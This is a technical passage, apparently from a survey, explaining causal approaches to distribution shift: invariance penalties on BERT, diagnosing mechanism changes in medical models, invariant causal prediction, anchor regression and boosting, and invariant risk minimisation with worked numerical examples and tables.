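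Suppose the label causes the text, and a model predicts from a review, $X$, whether the reviewer liked a film, $Y$. Its prediction should not depend on the film's genre, $Z$. If reviewers liked 70% of the romances and 30% of the horror films, a perfect model that looks only at words of praise will predict "liked" at those same rates. Its predictions are therefore associated with genre even though it ignores genre. Among films that reviewers liked, however, its predictions do not vary with genre, so the right requirement is that $f(X)$ be independent of $Z$ given $Y$. Forcing the model to predict "liked" equally often for both genres would make at least 20% of its predictions wrong if the genres were equally common.

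Now suppose the text causes the label. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and the prediction should not depend on whether the review is positive or negative. Book reviews may be more positive than others, and book buyers may also vote "helpful" more readily. A model that scores only the quality of the writing should then give similar scores to positive and negative reviews overall, so $f(X)$ should be independent of the sentiment $Z$. But among reviews with many helpful votes, the negative ones will tend to be better written, because fewer of them are book reviews, which get votes more easily. Requiring independence given the label $Y$ would penalise the model for scoring these better-written reviews higher.

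If the association in this second case comes from how the data were selected, rather than from a common cause such as the type of product, independence given $Y$ can again be the right requirement.

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty, or regulariser, to the training loss. It measures how far the predictions are from the required independence. The marginal penalty compares the distribution of predictions across values of $Z$, and the conditional penalty does so separately within each label. They tested both penalties on BERT, a widely used language model, with Amazon reviews. The tasks were to predict helpful votes, which the text causes, and whether a product had the tag "Clothing", which affects the text. In both tasks, they controlled how strongly the label was correlated with the review's star rating, which they used as a proxy for sentiment.

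The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty made the clothing model more sensitive to these swaps than it was with no penalty. When the association between label and sentiment reversed, the ordinary models lost much of their accuracy, and the one that predicted helpful votes did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

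A further test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a word such as "not" often accompanies the label "contradiction". Its writers composed sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, with little loss of overall accuracy, and the marginal penalty did not help. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label.

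The method needs data from only one environment, but someone has to name and measure $Z$ in advance. The independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, so a model could satisfy it and still fail a stress test.

### Finding the mechanism that changed

A causal graph can help explain why a model failed. At the second clinic, the rates of smoking, disease and cough are all lower than at the first, so testing each variable separately would detect three changes. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) instead tests whether each variable has the same distribution given its causal parents. For the two clinics, this test would detect only the change in smoking.

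Real data have too many combinations of parent values to compare one by one. The researchers therefore weight the examples so that the parents have the same distribution in both environments, and then test whether the variable's average still differs.

They applied this to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. On held-out American cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. In their graph, age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the photographs. The tests found changes in every part of the graph. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories occurred at different rates even after adjusting for age and sex, and the photographs differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex.

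The second application was a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will stay longer than three days. It was transferred from general to cardiac units, and again several mechanisms had changed, including those for patients' other illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues tried a standard fairness correction that used only data from the general units. The correction cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but in the cardiac units the gap grew to 11.4.

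A significant result in such a test is evidence that a mechanism changed, but a non-significant result is only weak evidence that it stayed the same, since the sample may be too small or the change may not affect the average. The tests also cannot examine unrecorded variables. The intensive-care data, for example, did not include the reason for admission, which probably caused many of the other differences.

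### Splitting a drop in performance

Knowing that a mechanism changed does not tell a developer how much it mattered, and some changes have no effect on a given model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the loss of accuracy between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and target. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on examples with input $x$ in the old and new environments. The two are comparable only for inputs that occur in both, so the method constructs a shared distribution $M$ that favours such inputs. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

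$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}
+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}
+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_M[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}
$$

To estimate $M$, the researchers train a classifier to predict which environment an example came from and give more weight to examples whose environment is hard to predict. They tested the method on models that predict employment from US census data and models that classify land use from satellite images. The table gives each term in percentage points of accuracy lost.

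| Model and change of environment | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, people up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, older to newer, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, older to newer, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

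Each employment model had a different remedy. The researchers had left education out of the West Virginia model, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The model trained only on young people improved from 66% to 73% with data from all ages. When young people were too common in the training data, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

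DANN trains a network to represent old and new images so that their representations are hard to tell apart. It reduced the loss due to changed inputs, but the relation between its representation and the label became less stable, and the total loss hardly fell.

Cai and colleagues do not need a causal graph, but splitting a performance drop into changes in the inputs and changes in their relation to the outcome can hide the cause. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, describe a linear model whose error rises by the same amount whether $X$ causes $Y$ and the average of $X$ shifts, or $Y$ causes $X$ and the average of $Y$ shifts. The drop in performance alone is therefore not enough to identify which mechanism changed.

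One method takes the causal graph as given and divides the drop in accuracy among the graph's mechanisms using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. Suppose changing mechanism A alone lowers accuracy by 2 points, changing B alone lowers it by 1, and changing both lowers it by 5. A accounts for 2 points if it changes first and 4 if it changes after B, so its share is the average, 3. B's share, calculated the same way, is 2.

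Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They had removed older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training set reduced the performance drop by 36.6%.

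### When the measuring instrument changes

The most common statistical fix for changed inputs is importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. It suits covariate shift, but inputs can also differ because they were measured differently. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators try importance weighting and gain little, then discover that the hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient would produce different readings at each.

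Suppose the risk of sepsis is 10% at a heart rate of 100 and 20% at 110, and the new monitor reads 10 beats too high. A patient whose true heart rate is 100 now appears in the data as 110, and the model predicts a risk of 20%. Weighting the old examples differently doesn't correct this, because 20% of the old patients with a reading of 110 had sepsis, however much weight they receive. Subtracting 10 from each new reading does. Retraining on enough labelled patients from the second hospital would also work but take far longer.

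### If the graph is wrong or missing

All these methods depend on the graph, and Butler and colleagues write that graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete. Leaving out one selection node can void a guarantee with no sign of it in the training data. If hospitals in the lung-cancer example also prescribed different doses of aspirin, aspirin's effect on pain would vary, and the surgery estimator would no longer be stable. Adding nodes as a precaution can leave a method with fewer inputs to use. In Schrouff and colleagues' intensive-care example, so many mechanisms had changed that a method restricted to provably safe inputs would have had none left.

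Pearl and Bareinboim accept that selection diagrams require more knowledge than ordinary causal graphs, but they argue that anyone who applies a result in a new place relies on assumptions of this kind, and that a diagram opens those assumptions to criticism. In their view, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". This is a good argument for drawing the diagram, but the diagram may still be wrong. Researchers can test some of its assumptions against data, but different graphs can fit the same data equally well, as the reversed model of cough and disease showed.

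A rough graph may be enough for some decisions. Veitch and colleagues mainly needed to know whether the text causes the label and where the unwanted association comes from. Butler and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer model trained on photographs in which doctors have marked suspicious areas. Marking habits vary between doctors, which is reason enough to remove the marks from the images even if the rest of the graph is uncertain. Errors in the graph do not always make a diagnosis useless. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues gave their method a graph with the arrow reversed, it attributed the performance drop to more mechanisms than necessary, but the shares still added up to the full drop.

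*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) addresses causal diagrams that are too weak to give an exact answer. One can still ask how badly a classifier could perform in any environment that fits the diagram and the training data. Suppose that only the mechanism for cough may change at a new clinic, and that it may change in any way. The rule "disease if the patient coughs" has an error rate of 6.6% at the first clinic, but this could reach 100% at the new one if every healthy person and no sick person coughed. The rule "disease if the patient smokes and coughs" has an error rate of 5% at the first clinic. In the worst case, it would be wrong about every smoker and the 2% of non-smokers who are sick, for a total error rate of 51%. Declaring everyone healthy is wrong for 11% of patients, however the mechanism for cough changes.

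A developer can use such bounds to compare classifiers that are neither purely causal nor purely the best on the training data. In one of the paper's examples, such a classifier does nearly as well as possible in every environment considered. Partial transportability requires less of the diagram, but someone still has to draw one, and the bounds hold only if it is right about which mechanisms stay the same.

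## How can stable relations be found from several environments?

Often nobody can draw the causal graph, or even say which mechanisms differ between two hospitals. If a developer has labelled data from several environments, the differences between them can replace some of that knowledge. A relation that differs between two hospitals is unlikely to hold at a third, so several statistical methods search for relations that stay the same across environments.

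### Invariant causal prediction

The target's relation to its causal parents is the same in every environment that leaves the target's own mechanism alone. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this fact into a way of finding the parents:

1. For each subset of the inputs, including the empty set, test whether the target's relation to that subset is the same in all environments.
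2. Keep every subset that passes, meaning that the test found no significant difference.
3. Return the inputs that all the passing subsets have in common.

The user has to say which environment each example came from, but not what makes the environments different. The faster of the paper's two tests fits a single linear regression to the pooled data, and the subset passes if the errors have a similar mean and variance in every environment. The empty set passes if the target has the same distribution in every environment.

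The earlier example, where the target $Y$ has one cause $X_1$ and one effect $X_2$, shows how this works. In environment A, $X_1 \leftarrow \varepsilon_1$, $Y \leftarrow X_1 + \varepsilon_2$ and $X_2 \leftarrow Y + \varepsilon_3$, and each noise term has variance 1. In environment B, $X_1$ has variance 4. In environment C, the noise in $X_2$ has variance 9. The table gives the best weights and the mean squared error for each subset of predictors.

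| Inputs used | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | error 2 |
| $X_1$ | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 |
| $X_2$ | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.83, error 0.83 | weight 0.18, error 1.64 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.9 and 0.1, error 0.9 |

With unlimited data from A and B, the two subsets that pass are $X_1$ alone and $X_1$ with $X_2$. They share only $X_1$, so the method correctly returns $X_1$. With data from all three environments, the only subset that passes is $X_1$ alone, and the method returns the same answer.

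The method comes with a guarantee. Let $S^*$ be the set of causal parents, $\hat S$ the set that the method returns, and $\alpha$ the significance level of each test, such as 5%. Then

$$\Pr(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The chance of naming even one false cause is at most $\alpha$. The set $S^*$ is stable, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If $S^*$ passes, the intersection of all passing subsets lies within $S^*$, so it includes no false cause. This argument relies only on the test of $S^*$, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of subsets tested.

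Peters and colleagues compared the method with six others on data from 100 kinds of simulated system. Its rate of false causes stayed within the 5% limit, while every other method reached 40% or more in some systems. It did less well at finding the complete set of parents, coming first in 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, which infers causal direction from noise that is not normally distributed.

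### Why the answer is often empty

The guarantee limits false causes but not missed ones. A method that always returned the empty set would satisfy it, and invariant causal prediction often returns the empty set.

This happens with environments A and C. Only the noise in $X_2$ differs between them, and $X_2$ is an effect of the target, so $Y$ has the same distribution in both. The set containing only $X_1$ passes, but so does the empty set, so no variable is in every passing set. With data from only one environment, the empty set always passes, so the method never identifies a cause.

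Changing the causes is usually enough to avoid this, but not always. Peters and colleagues give an example in which the target has two parents:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow -X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

Without any intervention, the two effects of $X_1$ on the target cancel, which leaves $Y = \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$. Setting $X_1$ to 0 gives the same result. Setting $X_2$ to 0 gives $Y = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_3$, which has the same distribution if $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ do. The empty set therefore passes even though the data include an intervention on each parent. This result requires a coincidence in the coefficients and interventions that set each parent to its own average. For linear models with normally distributed noise, the paper proves that the method can identify all the parents if every input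 has a separate intervention that sets it to a value other than its average.

Too little data can also leave the answer empty. When the faster test applies one weight for $X_2$ to both environments A and B, the errors have variances of 0.70 and 0.85. With 100 examples from each environment, the test would usually fail to detect a difference that small. Both $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone would then pass, and these two subsets have no input in common.

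Correlated inputs make this more likely. In a study of which American pupils earn a university degree, Peters and colleagues treated pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college as one environment and the rest as another. Of the 8,192 possible subsets of inputs, 1,565 passed. The empty set failed because the share of pupils who earned a degree differed between the two groups. The analysis found significant effects for only two inputs, a pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree.

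### The cost of the search

With $p$ inputs there are $2^p$ subsets, so each extra input doubles the work of testing them all. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tests every subset, and they report a search time of 0.07 seconds for six inputs and 1.57 seconds for ten. At the same time per subset as in the ten-input search, 30 inputs would take about 19 days.

The search can stop early if the empty set passes, because the answer is then empty. But getting a useful answer requires testing all the subsets or ruling some out beforehand. One way to rule out subsets is to assume that the target has at most a few causes. Another is to keep only the inputs selected by an ordinary prediction method such as the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. If this selection retains all the causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the overall guarantee weakens to $1 -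 2\alpha$.

Peters and colleagues used both shortcuts on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment was 160 ordinary samples, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each had one gene deleted. The researchers preselected ten possible causes for each target gene, tested subsets of at most three, and held back some of the deletions to check the answers. The method found eight effects that they could check, and in six of them, deleting the supposed cause changed the target gene's activity. A random guess would have been right 9.2% of the time, and no established method got more than two of its top eight right. The result was sensitive to the settings. With a looser requirement for model fit, the method found 21 effects, of which nine were correct.

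Newer work includes *Causal invariance learning via efficient nonconvex optimization* (2024) and *Bayesian invariance modeling of multi-environment data* (2025). Both are among the main readings in *Invariance, Causality, and Applications* (Blei, 2026), the syllabus of a doctoral seminar at Columbia University.

### Choosing the stable subset that predicts best

A developer who wants accurate predictions may not care which inputs are causes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run the same kind of test on every subset of inputs, but then choose the passing subset with the lowest error on validation data rather than taking the intersection.

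With environments A and B, this method uses both inputs, because together they give an error of 0.5, while $X_1$ alone gives an error of 1. That is the better choice if the next environment resembles A or B, but if it resembles C, the error rises to 2.5, while $X_1$ alone would still give 1. The method can exclude an unstable input only if the training environments happened to disturb it. When the researchers simulated environments in which only some of the target's effects changed, the method usually dropped those effects and kept the rest.

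When the tests have too little data to detect real differences, nearly every subset passes, and the two methods also err in opposite directions. Invariant causal prediction returns few causes or none, and a predictor with no inputs gives everyone the same prediction. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues selects most or all of the inputs, which amounts to ordinary training on the pooled data. A developer using it would get no protection against shift and might not realise it.

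The method works better with more environments. In simulations with three causes and three other inputs, it did about as well as a regression on the true causes once it had data from more than five. For larger problems, the paper proposes a greedy search that adds or removes one input at a time. This search took 1.2 seconds with 30 inputs, but it is not guaranteed to find a stable subset even if one exists.

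A relation that is stable across the training environments is not guaranteed to be stable in the next one. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) therefore also uses unlabelled data from the new environment. In its main example, researchers have measured three blood-cell traits in untreated mice. The first trait affects the second, and the second affects the third. They then give other mice a drug that directly changes the first and third traits, and they want to predict the second, which they have not measured in these mice. In untreated mice the third trait predicts the second better than the first does, but only the first keeps its relation to the second under the drug.

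The method does not require this graph in advance. It treats the environment as another variable and uses the patterns of statistical independence in all the data to infer which graphs are possible. It then searches for subsets of inputs such that, once those inputs are known, the environment provides no further information about the target. Among these subsets, it selects the one that predicts best in the training data. Unlike basic invariant causal prediction, the method allows for hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the target.

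Without labels from the new environment, nobody can directly check whether the target's own mechanism has changed there. Magliacane and colleagues point out that an effect of the target can sometimes settle the question. Suppose a second clinic has recorded who smokes and who coughs but has not yet diagnosed anyone. If smokers and non-smokers each cough as often there as at the first clinic, then the clinic probably has no direct influence on the disease, since such an influence would normally have changed the rate of coughing. This reasoning assumes that two changes have not cancelled each other out.

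### Anchor regression

Subset selection either keeps or discards each input. Anchor regression (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) keeps all the inputs and adjusts their weights to reduce the model's reliance on unstable relations.

The method requires an anchor, $A$, a variable that records where the differences in the data come from, such as the hospital or the year. Nothing else in the system may affect it. For a linear model with weights $b$, the residual $Y - X^\top b$ is the part of the target that the model fails to predict. Let $P_A$ denote the part of a quantity that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, $P_A$ of the residual is simply the average residual at each hospital. Anchor regression splits the residual into this part and the rest, and minimises

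$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((1-P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

where $\gamma \ge 0$ is a number that the user chooses. For example, suppose a model's residuals average $+2$ at one hospital and $-2$ at another of the same size, with a variance of 3 within each. The mean squared error is $3 + 4 = 7$, and the anchor loss is $3 + 4\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ makes it costly to be systematically wrong about a whole hospital.

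Three values of $\gamma$ give well-known methods:

- With $\gamma = 0$, differences between hospitals do not count, and the model fits only the relation within each hospital. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor.
- With $\gamma = 1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, because the two parts of the residual are uncorrelated. This is least squares.
- As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the model has to remove any linear relation between the residual and the anchor. This is instrumental variables regression, a standard method in economics for estimating causal effects in the presence of hidden confounders. It recovers the causal weights if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and if the anchor varies in enough ways to determine every weight.

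An example from the paper shows how $\gamma$ relates to the size of a shift. The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $H$ is a hidden confounder, and all the noise has variance 1:

$$H \leftarrow \varepsilon_H, \qquad X \leftarrow A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

Substituting the first two rules into the third gives the residual for any weight $b$:

$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y$$

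Only the first term depends on the anchor, so the anchor loss is

$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + \gamma(1-b)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $b = (4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. This is 2 for partialling out, 1.67 for least squares, and 1 for instrumental variables, which recover the true causal effect.

Now suppose that in a new environment something shifts $X$ by a fixed amount $t$ in place of $A$. The first term of the residual becomes $(1-b)t$, and the mean squared error is

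$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + t^2(1-b)^2$$

This is the anchor loss with $t^2$ in place of $\gamma$. The error never falls as the shift grows, so the anchor loss equals the worst error over all shifts of size up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The training shifts had size 1, so minimising the loss with $\gamma = 5$ minimises the worst error over shifts up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as large.

| $\gamma$ | Weight $b$ | Error with no shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.2 | Shift of 5 |
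|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (partialling out) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Infinite (instrumental variables) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal weight has the same error at every shift, but it is the best of the four only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same result for linear models in general, but the protection covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If the training hospitals differ in their patients' average age but prescribe drugs in the same way, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a new prescribing policy.

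The proof also holds when the anchor acts on the target or on the hidden variables. The limit of infinite $\gamma$ then no longer gives the causal effect, but the protection remains, and it can be more useful than knowing the effect. In a second simulation, the researchers shifted the hidden confounder instead of $X$. The true causal weight did worse than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ at every size of shift they plotted.

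The method takes little computing. For $\gamma = 4$, a developer exaggerates the differences between hospitals by moving each hospital's averages twice as far from the overall averages, then runs ordinary least squares. If the average blood pressure at one hospital is 10 points above the overall average, the developer adds 10 points to the reading of every patient there, and adjusts the other inputs and the target in the same way.

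Because the method compares only averages across environments, it can miss changes that the subset tests detect. In environments A, B and C above, every variable has an average of zero, so the average residual is zero in each environment whatever the weights. Anchor regression therefore gives the same answer here as pooled least squares for every positive $\gamma$, even though the relation between $Y$ and $X_2$ changes greatly.

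### Anchor boosting

Linear models are often too simple for medical data. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) combines the anchor loss with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

In ordinary boosting with squared error, each new tree fits the current residuals. In anchor boosting, it fits each patient's residual plus $\gamma - 1$ times the average residual at that patient's hospital. With $\gamma = 5$, a patient with a residual of 1 at a hospital where the average is 2 has a target of $1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$. The new tree therefore focuses on errors shared by patients at the same hospital.

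Each tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, and adds the same number to the prediction for every patient in a leaf. Ordinary boosting can set these numbers one leaf at a time. Under the anchor loss, the numbers depend on one another because patients from the same hospital end up in different leaves. The algorithm therefore solves for them together. An earlier proposal for anchor boosting lacked this step, which seems to matter most when $\gamma$ is large. A version for yes-or-no targets replaces the residuals with a similar quantity from a probit model. Training 1,000 trees on a million observations with 100 inputs took 30 to 60 seconds on a machine with 32 processor cores.

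The linear method's guarantee does not carry over to trees. For trees, Londschien and colleagues rely on the intuition that a model should be more robust if its average residuals are similar across environments. They also rely on the fact that trees cannot extrapolate to extreme values, because they predict a constant outside the range of their training data. They tested both methods on records of 400,000 intensive-care patients, where values of $\gamma$ above 1 improved predictions for some of the hospitals left out of training.

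Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult even for the linear method. In theory it should reflect how much larger the next shift will be than those in the training data, which nobody knows. The researchers left out one training dataset at a time and picked the $\gamma$ whose model predicted best on it. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for very different ones, such as a children's hospital. When they made the ordinary penalty on large weights ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ for the linear model fell by a factor of about ten, and they know of no explanation.

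### What may differ between environments

Each method permits some differences between environments and rules out others.

| Method | What may differ | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | The inputs, in any way | The target's mechanism, across the training environments |
| Best stable subset (Rojas-Carulla and colleagues) | Anything that leaves the chosen subset's relation to the target intact | That relation, in the new environment too |
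| Separating subset (Magliacane and colleagues) | The inputs, including in ways not seen in training | The target's mechanism, and any statistical independence that involves the target |
| Anchor regression | Averages, in directions seen in training and up to a chosen size | The linear effects between variables, and the noise |
| Anchor boosting | As for anchor regression, but without a proof | As for anchor regression, but without a proof |

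A direct change to the target causes problems for every method that selects subsets. If hospitals define sepsis differently, then with enough data every subset fails the test. Invariant causal prediction then returns no causes, which is uninformative but not wrong. In the experiments of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, when no subset passed, the algorithm returned the one with the weakest evidence of change, so a developer should check whether any subset passed. If only a few environments are suspect, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a subset that is stable in all but a set number of environments, without having to identify the exceptions.

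Searching for a stable $P(Y \mid X)$ can also be a mistake, because under label shift the stable relation is $P(X \mid Y)$. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) argues that different causal structures require incompatible kinds of invariance, and that enforcing the wrong one discards useful information.

A developer with a single large dataset can create environments by splitting it, as Peters and colleagues did using distance to a college. The variable used for the split must not be the target or one of its effects. Suppose the first clinic's developers treated patients who cough as one environment and everyone else as another. Among smokers, 80% of those with a cough and 5% of those without one have the disease. Smoking is the disease's only cause in that example, but its relation to the disease would appear to change between the groups, so the correct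 subset would fail the test.

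## How was invariance brought to neural networks, and why did it disappoint?

Invariant causal prediction and its relatives select or reweight inputs that each have a meaning of their own, such as smoking or blood pressure. In images, the same pixel can show a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so no set of pixels has a stable relationship to the label. Testing every subset would also be infeasible, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ of them. Words have a slightly more consistent meaning, but "not" can reverse one sentence and hardly matter in another.

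Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the things the camera captured, not between pixels. A model therefore has to compute something like "shape" and "background" from the pixels before it can keep one and discard the other.

### Learning what to keep

Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), treats a neural network as two functions. A representation $\Phi$ turns each input into one or more numbers, and a classifier $w$ predicts the label from those numbers. Training looks for a representation on which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment.

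Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. If the representation includes the background, the best classifier should trust it more in the second country than in the first. If the representation includes only the animal's shape, the same classifier can be best in both. Written as an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

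where $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$ and $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. The constraint alone isn't enough, because a representation that gives the same output for every image can satisfy it too. The sum of risks is there to pick the most accurate predictor among those that qualify.

There is an equivalent condition that does not mention classifiers. With the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the probability of each label given the representation. One classifier is therefore best everywhere exactly when those probabilities are the same everywhere. Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, writes this as

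$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

where $E$ is the environment. Once we know the representation, learning which environment an example came from tells us nothing more about its label.

This is the same kind of stability that invariant causal prediction tests for, and it has the same weakness under label shift. With data from the two clinics, IRM would discard coughing, even though sick people cough equally often at both.

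IRM also needs a record of where the data came from, which developers often destroy by shuffling. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike, which removed the information about what stays stable from one writer to another.

### From two levels to one penalty

IRM is a two-level optimization problem. To check the constraint for one candidate representation, a developer would have to find the best classifier in each environment, and repeat the search after every small change to the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced this two-level problem with a single loss in three steps.

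1. Turn the constraint into a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The obvious measure is the distance between $w$ and the best weights, but it behaves badly. As a representation's use of an unstable input shrinks towards zero, the best weight on that input grows to compensate, so the penalty jumps at exactly the representation that training should find.
2. Use the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ instead. It changes smoothly, and for a linear classifier and a convex loss it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.
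3. Fix the classifier. Doubling $w$ and halving $\Phi$ leaves every prediction the same, so nothing is lost by setting $w$ to the number 1 and letting $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself.

The result is called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient is zero in an environment if multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce its error there. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much a zero gradient matters relative to accuracy. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary ERM.

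The third step relies on linear classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that a predictor could have zero penalty under a linear classifier without being invariant, and left open whether the rest of the loss would always rule out such predictors.

### Colored MNIST

To test the method on images, the researchers built a dataset in which colour is a shortcut by design. They first label MNIST digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip each label with probability 25%, so even a model that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They colour the digit red if the resulting label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with probability 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

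Colour therefore predicts the label correctly for 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, more often than shape does, but for only 10% of test examples. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |
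| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM did far worse than guessing in the test environment. IRM came within about six points of the greyscale model, whose inputs contained no colour.

A simplified version with two clues, colour and shape, shows how the penalty does this. The label and both clues are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient in the penalty is then $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\,\Phi]$. If the model uses colour alone, its best output on the pooled training data is $\pm 0.7$. The gradient is $-0.07$ in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, because the model should be more confident there, and $+0.07$ in the one where colour is right 80% of the time, because it should be less confident. If the model uses shape alone, its best output is $\pm 0.5$, and the gradient is zero in both environments. The losses in the two environments add up to 0.51 for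 colour and 0.75 for shape, so shape has the lower penalised loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25.

The published comparison favored IRM because the method's designers chose its settings, including $\lambda$, partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a real developer would not have access to. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* and rerun the experiment with random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 usually beat ERM clearly on test loss, but the run that looked best on the training environments did notably worse in the test environment than a model that always outputs zero.

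### Equalising the errors

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare environments by the size of a model's error rather than by its best classifier. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), has a simple version called V-REx that penalises the variance of the risks:

$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big)$$

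On Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments, while the shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both. A large enough $\beta$ favours the shape rule, although its error rate is higher in each environment.

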